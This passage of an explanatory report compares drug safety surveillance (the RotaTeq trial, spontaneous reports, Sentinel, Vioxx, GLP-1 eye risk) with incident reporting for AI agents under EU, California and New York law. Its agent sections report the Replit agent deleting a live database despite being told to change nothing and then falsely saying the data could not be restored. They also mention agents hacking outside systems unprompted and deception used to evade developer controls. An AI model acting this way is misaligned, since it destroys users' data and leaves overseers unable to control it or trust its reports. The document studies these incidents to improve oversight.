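The designers tested the whole plan on simulated trials, where a harmless vaccine was stopped by mistake 6% of the time and otherwise succeeded. The false-stop rate was above 2.5% because the board checked after every case and against two boundaries. The designers chose not to correct for these repeated checks, accepting more false alarms in return for a better chance of catching a real harm. A vaccine that raised the risk sixfold or more would almost certainly be stopped.

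For a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk, the simulated chance of stopping the trial was 85% or 91%, depending on which of two estimates the simulation used. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because they apply RotaShield's relative risks to REST's assumed background rate. At that rate, a 22-fold risk from day three to day 14 would cause about 12 extra cases among 35,000 vaccinated infants. An excess of one in 10,000 would mean only three or four extra cases, which would be harder to detect.

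60,000 infants were not enough to meet the final limit, so Merck enrolled another 10,000. With about 70,000 infants, the trial met its criteria and found a similar risk of intussusception in both groups. A conventional trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000. But with the flexible design, Merck could not know beforehand how long the trial would last or what it would cost.

### Harms that REST was too small to find

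REST had not shown that RotaTeq was free of risk, and regulators asked for further studies after approval. A trial of a competing vaccine, Rotarix, in more than 60,000 infants had also found no sign of a link to intussusception. Surveillance later found that both vaccines can cause it, with about one to six extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants. Yen and colleagues collected the estimates below. The last two columns cover children born in a single year, up to age five.

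| Country | Extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants | Rotavirus hospital stays prevented | Intussusception hospital stays caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 2.0–3.7 (Rotarix) | 11,551 | 41 |
| Brazil | 1.5 (Rotarix) | 69,572 | 55 |
| Australia | 5.6 (both vaccines) | 6,528 | 14 |
| United States | 5.3 (Rotarix), 0.7–1.5 (RotaTeq) | 53,444 | 35–166 |

At these rates, REST's 35,000 vaccinated infants would have had between zero and two extra cases, on top of about five that would have happened anyway. No analysis could have distinguished the extra cases from the expected ones. By a standard sample-size formula, a trial would need more than 800,000 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting three extra cases per 100,000, even if all the extra cases fell in the week after the first dose.

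Unlike RotaShield, the newer vaccines stayed in use. In Mexico, vaccinating the babies born in one year prevented an estimated 663 deaths from rotavirus and caused two from intussusception. Regulators could compare the two because they had measured the benefit as well as the harm.

The risk also varied between places. In Mexico it rose after the first dose of Rotarix, but in Brazil it rose only after the second. One suggested reason is that Brazilian infants received an oral polio vaccine at the same time, which can weaken the response to the first rotavirus dose. Studies in several African countries found no increase. So even a very large trial in one country might have given the wrong estimate for another.

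India took a different approach with its own vaccine, ROTAVAC. The phase III trial had only 6,799 infants, too few to detect a small risk of intussusception. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* (Bhandari, Antony and colleagues, 2020) describes how the government introduced the vaccine in parts of three states while researchers looked for cases at 35 hospitals. Infants there received almost 500,000 first doses. The researchers found no significant increase in risk, but with only three confirmed cases within 21 days of the first or second dose, the 95% confidence interval still allowed for a risk about five times normal. Intussusception is so rare at that age that even a fivefold risk would mean few extra cases.

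### What made REST possible

Merck could design REST only because researchers had already identified the harm from RotaShield. Merck's researchers knew from those earlier cases which illness to look for, at what age, and in which weeks after a dose. Without that knowledge, they would have had no reason to compare the first week with the following ones, or to build a trial of 70,000 infants around one bowel condition.

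They also needed a definition that different doctors would apply in the same way. A committee that did not know which infants had received the vaccine checked every suspected case against fixed rules for scans, surgery and tissue samples. For the refund agent, reviewers could count "two payments for the same return" in this way, but "harmful behaviour" would be too vague.

The placebo group gave a background rate from the same clinics over the same period, so the result did not depend on the assumed rate of 50 cases per 100,000 being correct. The shop could do something similar by sending a random half of its refund requests to employees, who also pay some customers twice. But it would have to count cases more carefully than Merck did, because six double payments caused by one fault would be a good reason to stop but would not be six independent pieces of evidence.

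REST's staff phoned or visited each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose, rather than waiting for parents to report problems. They then made contact every six weeks until a year after the first dose or until the site closed. A tracking system reminded them when a contact was overdue, and Merck chose sites for their ability to do this work, not for the number of infants they could enrol. The trial completed its safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of infants. Such complete follow-up mattered because there were so few cases. With cases split four to four between the groups, missing one in the placebo group would have made a harmless vaccine look worse, and missing one in the vaccine group could have hidden a real risk.

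REST was a less powerful test for harms that nobody had named in advance. Staff recorded serious illnesses in all the infants, and the safety board reviewed these illnesses every six months, but the trial had no stopping boundaries for them. Regulators asked Merck for detailed data on milder side effects from only 5,000 to 10,000 infants. Even if all 10,000 had received the vaccine and none had shown a particular side effect, that side effect could still have affected one infant in 3,300.

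## How are a drug's rare harms found after approval?

Once a drug is on sale, regulators often learn of an unexpected harm through spontaneous reports from doctors, patients and drug companies. These reports can reveal an illness too rare for any trial to find, but not how often the drug causes it, because most cases go unreported and the reports leave out patients who take the drug without trouble. To estimate the risk, researchers need records of everyone who took the drug, whether or not they fell ill. Studies of such records, along with surveillance after approval, make up phase IV of a drug's testing.

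### From one patient to a label change

Suppose a patient's liver fails a month after she starts a new drug. In the United States, her doctor can report this to the FDA or to the manufacturer, but doesn't have to. The manufacturer must report the cases it learns of, including any it finds in scientific papers. *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022) lists the only four elements a case needs to count: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and a harmful reaction. The company checks whether the reaction was serious and whether the drug's label already mentions it, and asks the doctor for missing details. If the reaction is both serious and new, the company has 15 days to send its report.

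Experts at the company and the FDA then judge whether the drug probably caused the illness. They consider how soon the illness followed the first dose and whether another drug or disease could explain it, but they have no fixed formula for combining these facts. One report is rarely enough to decide, but several similar ones may be a signal, a pattern that suggests a new harm and warrants investigation.

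The FDA publishes a quarterly list of potential signals of serious drug risks. According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a drug's appearance on the list means the agency is evaluating the signal, not that it has found that the drug caused the harm. The evaluation may end with no action, a new warning on the label, special conditions for the drug's use, a demand for more data, or the drug's suspension or withdrawal.

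### What the FDA's new database changed

On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven separate databases. Each year, the old databases together took in about six million reports and cost about $37 million to run. The FDA expects AEMS to save about $120 million over five years. AEMS first covered drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal products, with medical devices, human food and tobacco products due to follow by the end of May.

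AEMS mainly makes reports quicker to find. The old drug database published them every quarter, while the new dashboards refresh daily. The duty to report hasn't changed, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), so AEMS doesn't bring in the cases that doctors never report. It also can't publish a report until it receives it, and companies and hospitals often report late, at least with medical devices. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, describes a study in which nearly 30% of device reports from September 2019 to December 2022 were late or lacked valid dates.

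Faster publication also gives the FDA less time to check what it publishes. According to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, it was unclear how the agency would verify reports in real time. The FDA warns that the database contains many duplicates, that the reports are unconfirmed, and that they can't be used to estimate how often a harm occurs. In *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, Fiscus (2026) expects more people to misread the vaccine reports, partly because the search results leave out much of each patient's story.

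### Finding drugs with unusually many reports of one illness

With millions of reports, experts can't spot every pattern by reading. Disproportionality analysis compares the mix of reports on one drug with the mix on all others. In an invented example, the FDA has 1,000 reports on a new drug, of which 40 concern liver failure. It has 1,000,000 reports on other drugs, of which 4,000 concern liver failure. The proportional reporting ratio is:

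(40 / 1,000) ÷ (4,000 / 1,000,000) = 4% ÷ 0.4% = 10

If reports on the new drug had the same mix as the rest, only four would concern liver failure. British researchers proposed a rule in 2001 that is now common. It treats a combination of drug and illness as a possible signal if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a difference too large to be easily explained by chance. Checking 1,000 drugs against 1,000 illnesses takes a million comparisons, so some combinations will stand out by chance. The FDA therefore also uses a method that moves ratios based on only a few reports closer to 1.

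A ratio of 10 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. The 40 reports could come from 20,000 patients or from 20 million, and the ratio would be the same. Patients may also have had liver disease before they took the drug.

The ratio also depends on reports of the drug's other side effects. Suppose the drug also causes nausea, and patients send in another 9,000 reports about that. Liver failure now accounts for 40 of 10,000 reports, or 0.4%, and the ratio falls to 1, so the signal disappears even though the same number of patients have had liver failure. Publicity can raise the ratio. If a television programme about the drug triples the reports of liver failure to 120 while the other 960 stay the same, the ratio rises to about 28, although the drug is no more dangerous.

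### How many cases go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) compared spontaneous reports with the cases found by more intensive searches. In the median study, 94% of harmful reactions had gone unreported. The rate ranged from 82% to 98% across the middle half of the studies, which makes it hard to correct for the missing cases. Ten reports could represent about 56 cases if 82% went unreported, or 500 if 98% did.

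Doctors don't reliably report severe reactions either. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4% reached the national reporting programme. But at one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. Reporting rates can differ widely between places, even for similar illnesses.

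Newer work hasn't produced a better general figure. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, published in 2026, still calls the extent of under-reporting unknown and cites a 2006 estimate that 5% to 10% of reactions are reported. It also says that reports to the European database rose after a 2012 change in the law, mainly because people outside the health professions sent in more reports of non-serious reactions. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists other reasons reporting rates change, including media attention and how new a drug is, and notes that nobody can separate their effects. A rise in reports is therefore weak evidence that a drug is causing more harm.

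Complaints about the refund agent would have similar gaps. Customers who receive too little will probably write in, but those who receive too much may not. The shop does have the advantage of knowing from its own records how many refunds the agent handled.

### Counting everyone who took the drug

Active surveillance looks for harms among people who took a drug, instead of waiting for someone to report one. The FDA's Sentinel system uses records from US health insurers and hospitals, which show who collected a prescription and who later received a diagnosis. The insurers and hospitals keep their own data, run the FDA's analyses on it and return the results. Because the records include patients who stayed well, researchers can calculate how many people per 100,000 fell ill each year.

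Researchers still need a fair comparison, because people who take a drug differ from people who don't. They can compare people who take the drug with patients who started a different drug for the same disease. They can also compare each patient with themselves, which statisticians call a self-controlled design.

Suppose 100 patients each took a painkiller for 30 days, and each had a stomach bleed at some point in the same year. If the painkiller had no effect, about eight of the bleeds should fall within the 30 days. If 20 do, there were 20 bleeds in 30 days on the drug and 80 in the other 335 days, so bleeding was about 2.8 times as frequent on the drug. A patient's genes or long-standing smoking habit can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both periods.

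Manish Patel and colleagues used this design in 2011 to study the bowel condition intussusception after rotavirus vaccination in Mexico and Brazil. The design suits vaccines because the period of risk is short. It works less well for a drug that people take every day for years, because they have few days off the drug to compare. It can also mislead if the patient's health changes. If people took the painkiller because an ulcer had started to hurt, the bleeds would cluster around the treatment even if the painkiller were harmless.

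Regulators don't want to wait years for a result, so they reanalyse the data as new records arrive. As in the RotaTeq trial, these repeated checks cause extra false alarms. If researchers repeat a test with a 5% false-alarm rate at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result, the overall false-alarm rate rises to about 19%. The trial's designers accepted the extra alarms, but in routine surveillance researchers usually raise the threshold for an alarm instead.

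The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff developed a widely used test of this kind. Suppose a team expects two cases of an illness so far, based on the background rate. If it had planned to look only once, at this point, six cases would be enough for an alarm. If it checks after every case and plans to continue until the expected count reaches ten, it needs seven. Constant checking therefore requires slightly more cases for an alarm at any given point, but the team doesn't have to wait until the end to raise one.

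Jeffrey Brown and colleagues tried this method in 2007 on old records from nine US health plans. It raised an alarm for four of five known drug harms and for neither of the two drugs included as harmless comparisons. With the number of patients they had, the alarms came 13 to 39 months after the start of surveillance.

### Weight-loss drugs and a rare eye condition

On November 9, 2026, the FDA required a new warning on all GLP-1 drugs, a group of diabetes and weight-loss medicines that includes Ozempic, Wegovy and Mounjaro. FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026) describes a potential increased risk of NAION, a condition that causes sudden, painless and sometimes permanent loss of vision in one eye. The investigation took more than two years, and each kind of evidence had a different weakness.

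Every GLP-1 drug on the market had spontaneous reports of NAION, but these were hard to interpret. Many people who take the drugs have diabetes, high blood pressure or sleep apnoea, which all raise the risk of NAION. In the general population over 50, NAION affects 2.3 to 10.2 people per 100,000 a year, so some patients would have developed it without the drug.

The FDA began its review after a study from one academic centre appeared in July 2024. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) gives the main results:

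| Evidence | Comparison | Relative risk of NAION | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One centre's eye patients with type 2 diabetes | semaglutide against other types of drug | 4.28 | 1.62–11.29 |
| The same centre's overweight patients | semaglutide against other types of drug | 7.64 | 2.21–26.36 |
| 126 trials combined | GLP-1 drugs against placebo or other drugs | about 1.7 | not given |
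| Sentinel, type 2 diabetes | GLP-1 drugs against SGLT-2 inhibitors | 1.19 | 0.91–1.54 |
| Sentinel, type 2 diabetes | GLP-1 drugs against DPP-4 inhibitors | 1.43 | 1.02–2.01 |

The 126 trials included 134,253 patients but only 15 probable cases, 10 in people taking GLP-1 drugs and 5 in people taking a placebo. Given how long each group was followed, a split at least this unfavourable to the drugs would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so even the combined trials could not settle the question.

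Sentinel compared patients who had started GLP-1 drugs with patients who had started one of two other kinds of diabetes drug. The risk with GLP-1 drugs was clearly higher than with one of these kinds, but not clearly higher than with the other. A first study can be right that a harm may exist but greatly overstate it. In this case, the first study's estimates were far larger than Sentinel's, perhaps because it included only patients already referred to optic nerve specialists.

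Sentinel also recorded NAION in about 30 of every 100,000 patients a year, roughly five times the rate in the trials. The rate may be higher because Sentinel's patients all had diabetes, while trials often leave out people with other illnesses. Insurance records may also include some wrong diagnoses. The number of extra cases is therefore less certain than the ratios suggest.

European regulators had reached a similar view earlier. Denmark received its first reports of NAION in the summer of 2024 and had 28 by the end of May 2025, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect*. After two studies of Danish health registers, Denmark asked for a European review. The British regulator's Drug Safety Update (2026) cites that review's estimate of a roughly doubled risk in adults with type 2 diabetes, and says the condition may affect up to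 one in 10,000 people who take semaglutide. Nobody has established how the drugs might cause it. The FDA still decided that doctors should know about the possibility, because a patient who loses sight in one eye may need to stop the drug.

### Why heart attacks hid the harm of Vioxx

Spontaneous reports work best for an illness unusual enough to make a doctor wonder what caused it. The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, who often have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor had little reason to suspect the drug.

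The lower the relative risk, the more misleading a single case can be. With a 22-fold risk, like that of intussusception shortly after RotaShield, about 21 of every 22 cases in the risk period are due to the vaccine. If a drug only doubles the risk of a heart attack, half of the heart attacks among its users would have happened without it. Even an expert with a patient's full records usually can't tell whether the drug caused that patient's heart attack.

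A possible heart risk from Vioxx appeared in a large trial in 2000. Among about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx had raised the rate or naproxen had lowered it.

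A trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel compared the drug with a placebo in 2,586 people. Heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year with Vioxx and 0.78 with the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than five years on the market.

The difference is about one extra event for every 140 people treated for a year. RotaShield had caused about one extra case per 10,000 infants, yet spontaneous reports revealed the harm in less than a year. How quickly reports reveal a harm therefore depends less on how many people it affects than on how much it stands out from events that would have happened anyway.

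Because so many people took Vioxx, the total harm was large. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues studied the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan. In 2005 they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the relative risks from two trials to the whole country, so the estimate is rough, but even the lower figure far exceeds what spontaneous reports had suggested. In 2007, partly in response to Vioxx, Congress ordered the FDA to build the system that became Sentinel.

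The refund shop could miss a common error in the same way. If 2% of customers already dispute their refunds and the agent raises that share to 3%, no single complaint will look unusual. The shop would see the increase only by comparing the agent's cases with similar ones that employees handled.

### Late studies and slow withdrawals

When trials leave a question open, the FDA can approve a drug on condition that the company studies it further, but many companies are slow to finish. In 2017, Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 614 of these studies that the FDA had asked for in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years after the requests, companies had completed just over half of the studies and had not started about a fifth.

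Delays matter most for drugs with accelerated approval, because the early evidence for them is thinner. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished trials to confirm the benefit. Some of these approvals were recent, but 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. While a late trial continues, doctors prescribe the drug without the evidence that was supposed to justify its approval. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

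Regulators can also be slow to act on evidence they already have. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers products that companies or regulators withdrew somewhere in the world, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first published report of the harm to the first withdrawal was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, but a quarter of them took eight years or more.

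When a harm was reported sooner after launch, the drug was not withdrawn any faster after the report. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators had trouble deciding whether the drug had caused the harm, and acted inconsistently. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 worldwide. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between countries, since a drug's benefits can matter more where patients have fewer alternatives.

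In 71% of withdrawals, the best available evidence was no stronger than case reports. That share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, but the last group contained only 26 drugs. Withdrawals also appear to have become faster, but this trend needs caution because the review could include a drug launched in 2005 only if it was withdrawn within about eight years. Slower withdrawals of recent drugs are therefore missing from the figures.

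Waiting for stronger evidence can also harm patients. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* (Bennett, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) examined 15 drugs, including Vioxx, and one device, all with large sales and very serious harms. Doctors first reported these harms a median of 7.5 years after approval. Six of the drugs and the device later left the US market, a median of five years after the first report. The researchers chose these products because they had done so much harm, so the delays aren't typical of all drugs.

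The delays also had causes that better statistics wouldn't remove. The makers of four of the drugs paid a total of $1.7 billion in criminal fines for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious harms. Of 18 doctors who had published early reports, 11 said they had suffered for it, and five of them described verbal threats from a manufacturer.

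## How are harms caused by AI agents reported today?

A company whose AI agent causes harm usually has no duty under AI law to report it. The laws in force in December 2026 require reports only for serious cases, such as a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure, and nobody has to publish the individual reports. The public learns of most other cases from news stories and social media posts, which two large databases collect. Neither the official reports nor the databases include the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can show that a failure happens but not how often.

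### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for AI systems and for the most powerful models inside them. Under the European Union's *Article 73*, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. High-risk systems include those that employers use to choose between job applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

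- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Many of these terms are vague, and companies have complained that they can't tell which cases they would have to report.

After reporting, the company must investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the cause. This rule suits agents well because companies naturally respond to a failure by rewording the instructions or switching to a newer model, and either can make the failure impossible to reproduce.

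Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it probably covers very little so far. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, including the ones that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The refund agent would probably never count as high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary customer service.

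Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the law. Its deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

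The first report under the code covers the basic facts, including the dates, the harm, the model and the chain of events. The developer must update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the model's inputs, the outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. These reports give someone investigating an agent much more of what they need than a news story does.

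The code also asks for patterns that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses, which it defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. But near misses alone don't require an incident report. If an agent tried 40 times to delete a hospital's records and a permission check blocked every attempt, this part of the code wouldn't require the developer to report the attempts.

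### California and New York

California's law has applied since January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the duty to report falls on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to a model's weights without permission, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
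- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If the refund agent's average wrong refund were $50, it would have to issue 20 million wrong refunds to reach the financial threshold, equal to its entire workload for 20 months. Only the rule on deception covers cases where no harm has happened yet.

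The shop would also have no duty to report the harm it sees. That duty would fall on the developer of the shop's model, which may never hear of the harm.

The law proved too narrow within its first year. It did not apply when agents hacked outside systems without anyone telling them to, Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). In August, OpenAI, whose models were involved, called on the state to expand the law's safeguards. In September, the governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and in November the state released its next steps towards mandatory standards.

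New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. It differs from California's law mainly in its reporting deadline, which is 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws require almost the same content in reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can report incidents in both states. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

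| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Public summaries by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | the system's provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | national authorities, which notify the Commission | none required |
| EU, systemic-risk models (under the code) | the model's developer | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | none required |
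| California, SB 53 | the model's developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | the Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, the police or another suitable authority | none; first due January 1, 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | the model's developer | 72 hours | a new office in the Department of Financial Services | none; not yet in force |

California's reports are exempt from public records requests. Officials may share them with the governor, the legislature and other agencies, but CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may leave out details that companies call trade secrets. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of anonymous, combined information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the due dates but no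 filed summaries so far. The summaries could show whether reports are becoming more common, but probably not what went wrong in any one case.

### Databases built from news stories

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts much less serious cases. Anyone can submit a news article or other public account of an AI system that allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Editors review the submissions, group accounts of the same event under one incident number and write a short description of each event.

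The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to scan news from around the world, pick out articles about harm from AI and group those about the same event. It also records hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. In 2025 the OECD published a common framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. The EU is trying to align its own reporting with the OECD's work, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

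Both databases depend largely on the press, so finding the same event in both isn't independent confirmation. A small shop that loses $300 to a wrong refund will probably never appear in either. As with reports of harm from drugs, a rise in entries may reflect more publicity rather than more harm.

An entry in one of the databases can still lead to an official investigation. Developers that sign the EU's code agree to check incident databases, media reports and social media for serious incidents involving their models. A user's post could therefore result in a report with a root cause analysis, but only if the harm is serious enough.

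### What the record of the Replit deletion contains

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an agent from the programming company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it.

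The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1152, with the date, a short description, the companies allegedly responsible, the people allegedly harmed and links to published accounts. This is enough to establish that an agent with access to a live database can delete it against a user's instructions. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly and announced a separation between test and live databases.

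To find the cause, an investigator would need more.

| Missing information | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model and harness | whether the failure can be reproduced, and whether a later update fixed it |
| The agent's permissions | whether software could have blocked the deletion without blocking ordinary work |
| Length of the run, in steps | whether a short pilot could have included a similar run |
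| Number and timing of compactions, with the summaries | whether the instruction to change nothing was still in the agent's context |
| Number of comparable runs without a deletion | how often the failure happens |

The agent's own account can't fill these gaps. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A model produces such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, like its other answers. This agent had also just been wrong about whether the data could be restored. The commands it ran and its context at the time are much better evidence.

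Those records could distinguish between at least three explanations. Compaction might have removed the instruction, as Summer Yue believes happened when an agent deleted her email. The instruction might have been in the context but too far back to have much effect. Or the agent might have treated deleting the database as a repair that the instruction allowed. Pinning the instruction would help in the first case and perhaps the second, but in the third the user would need a clearer instruction or a database that the agent can't delete.

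How seriously to take the incident depends on the number of comparable runs. Suppose Replit's logs showed 200 runs in which an agent could alter a live database after a user had told it not to, and one ended in a deletion. That failure rate would be a good reason to withdraw the agent from such work. If there were 200,000 runs, the estimated rate would be one in 200,000. Both estimates are probably too high, because nobody would have searched the logs if the deletion hadn't happened. An investigator should therefore also count deletions in a period chosen independently of the incident.

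To judge an agent fairly, we also need to know how often people make the same mistake, because they delete live databases too. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab removed the wrong database directory during a repair, and the company lost about six hours of its users' data. If human contractors with the same access made this mistake once in 10,000 jobs, an agent that made it once in 200,000 would be an improvement. We can't tell from Incident 1152 whether Replit's agent makes this mistake more or less often than human contractors do.

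### Borrowing from drug safety

The idea of monitoring AI systems for harm, as drugs are monitored, began in medicine. Peter Embí, a medical informatics researcher, proposed calling it "algorithmovigilance" in 2021, after pharmacovigilance, the term for drug monitoring. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (2024), Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues argue that developers and regulators could adapt drug safety methods to detect, understand and prevent harms from AI after its release, mainly in healthcare but also elsewhere.

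The biggest difference between California's SB 53 and American drug safety rules is the threshold for a report. Both set a 15-day deadline, which for drug companies applies to serious reactions that aren't on the label. But a drug company must report even a single suspected case, while a financial loss must exceed $1 billion to count under SB 53. California will therefore probably receive too few reports to search them for unusual patterns, as the FDA does with drug reports.

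Simply lowering the threshold would produce too many reports. If the refund agent made a minor mistake in 1% of its runs, the shop alone would have to send 10,000 reports a month. Agents have no official label to separate new harms from known ones, but a developer could publish a list of known failures with its test results. Regulators could then ask for quick reports only of serious harms that aren't on the list.

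A drug's active ingredient also stays the same for years, whereas a company may replace an agent's model every few months. If reports don't record which versions of the model and harness were in use, complaints about an old version can make its replacement look dangerous, and a new version's faults can go unnoticed among old complaints.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) addresses what a report on an agent should contain. It groups the possible causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors include the model's training and tools. Contextual factors include the agent's instructions and any hostile text it read. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request. Public accounts rarely show which of these caused an incident, so the paper recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation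 and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.

In the Replit case, the permission to alter a live database was a system factor. A missing instruction would have been a contextual factor, and misreading an instruction that was present would have been a cognitive one. Sorting causes this way helps investigators identify which records to examine. But it explains only one incident at a time, and estimating how often such incidents happen requires a count of comparable runs.

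Near misses could provide evidence much sooner than completed harms. Suppose the refund agent overpays in one run in 100,000, but in one run in 1,000 it attempts an overpayment that the payment system blocks. The shop needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a blocked attempt, compared with about 300,000 for a completed overpayment. Near misses are a good guide to harms only if they have the same cause. If the completed overpayments all come from forged receipts that the payment system can't recognise, the shop would learn little about them by counting blocked attempts.

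Airlines have collected reports of near misses for decades. American pilots can report them confidentially to NASA, which runs the reporting system but doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to compare design choices such as whether a regulator should receive the reports and whether reporters can stay anonymous. People are more willing to report when they are protected from punishment, but a regulator that promises this protection gives up some of its power to act on what it learns.

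### Who holds the logs

Exposure should be easier to measure for agents than for drugs. A drug company doesn't know who swallowed its tablets, but software can record every run, tool call, permission and compaction. But one company may not have all of this information. The shop's model supplier may see each request to the model without knowing that the customer returned an empty box. The shop finds out about the box, but may not have kept the summary the agent was working from. Some business customers also arrange for their model supplier to keep no record of their requests.

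Outsiders usually see only what a company chooses to publish. Anthropic's figures on the length of agents' turns and OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, for example, came from the companies' own usage records. Such studies show that companies can count at large scale, but nobody outside the company can check the counts or ask for a different breakdown.

An arrangement like the FDA's Sentinel system would give regulators counts without giving them private conversations. AI developers would keep their logs and return only the answer to a regulator's question, such as how many runs had permission to delete a live database and how many deleted one without approval. They would need shared definitions, because one company might count a week of work as one run and another as 50. An independent auditor would also have to check some of the results, since each company would be counting its own failures.

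The EU regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also allows the AI Office to order companies it supervises to give it access to their AI systems, explain how the systems work and keep relevant data. These powers could help after an incident, but they don't create a regular count of agent runs, and independent researchers still can't see the companies' information.

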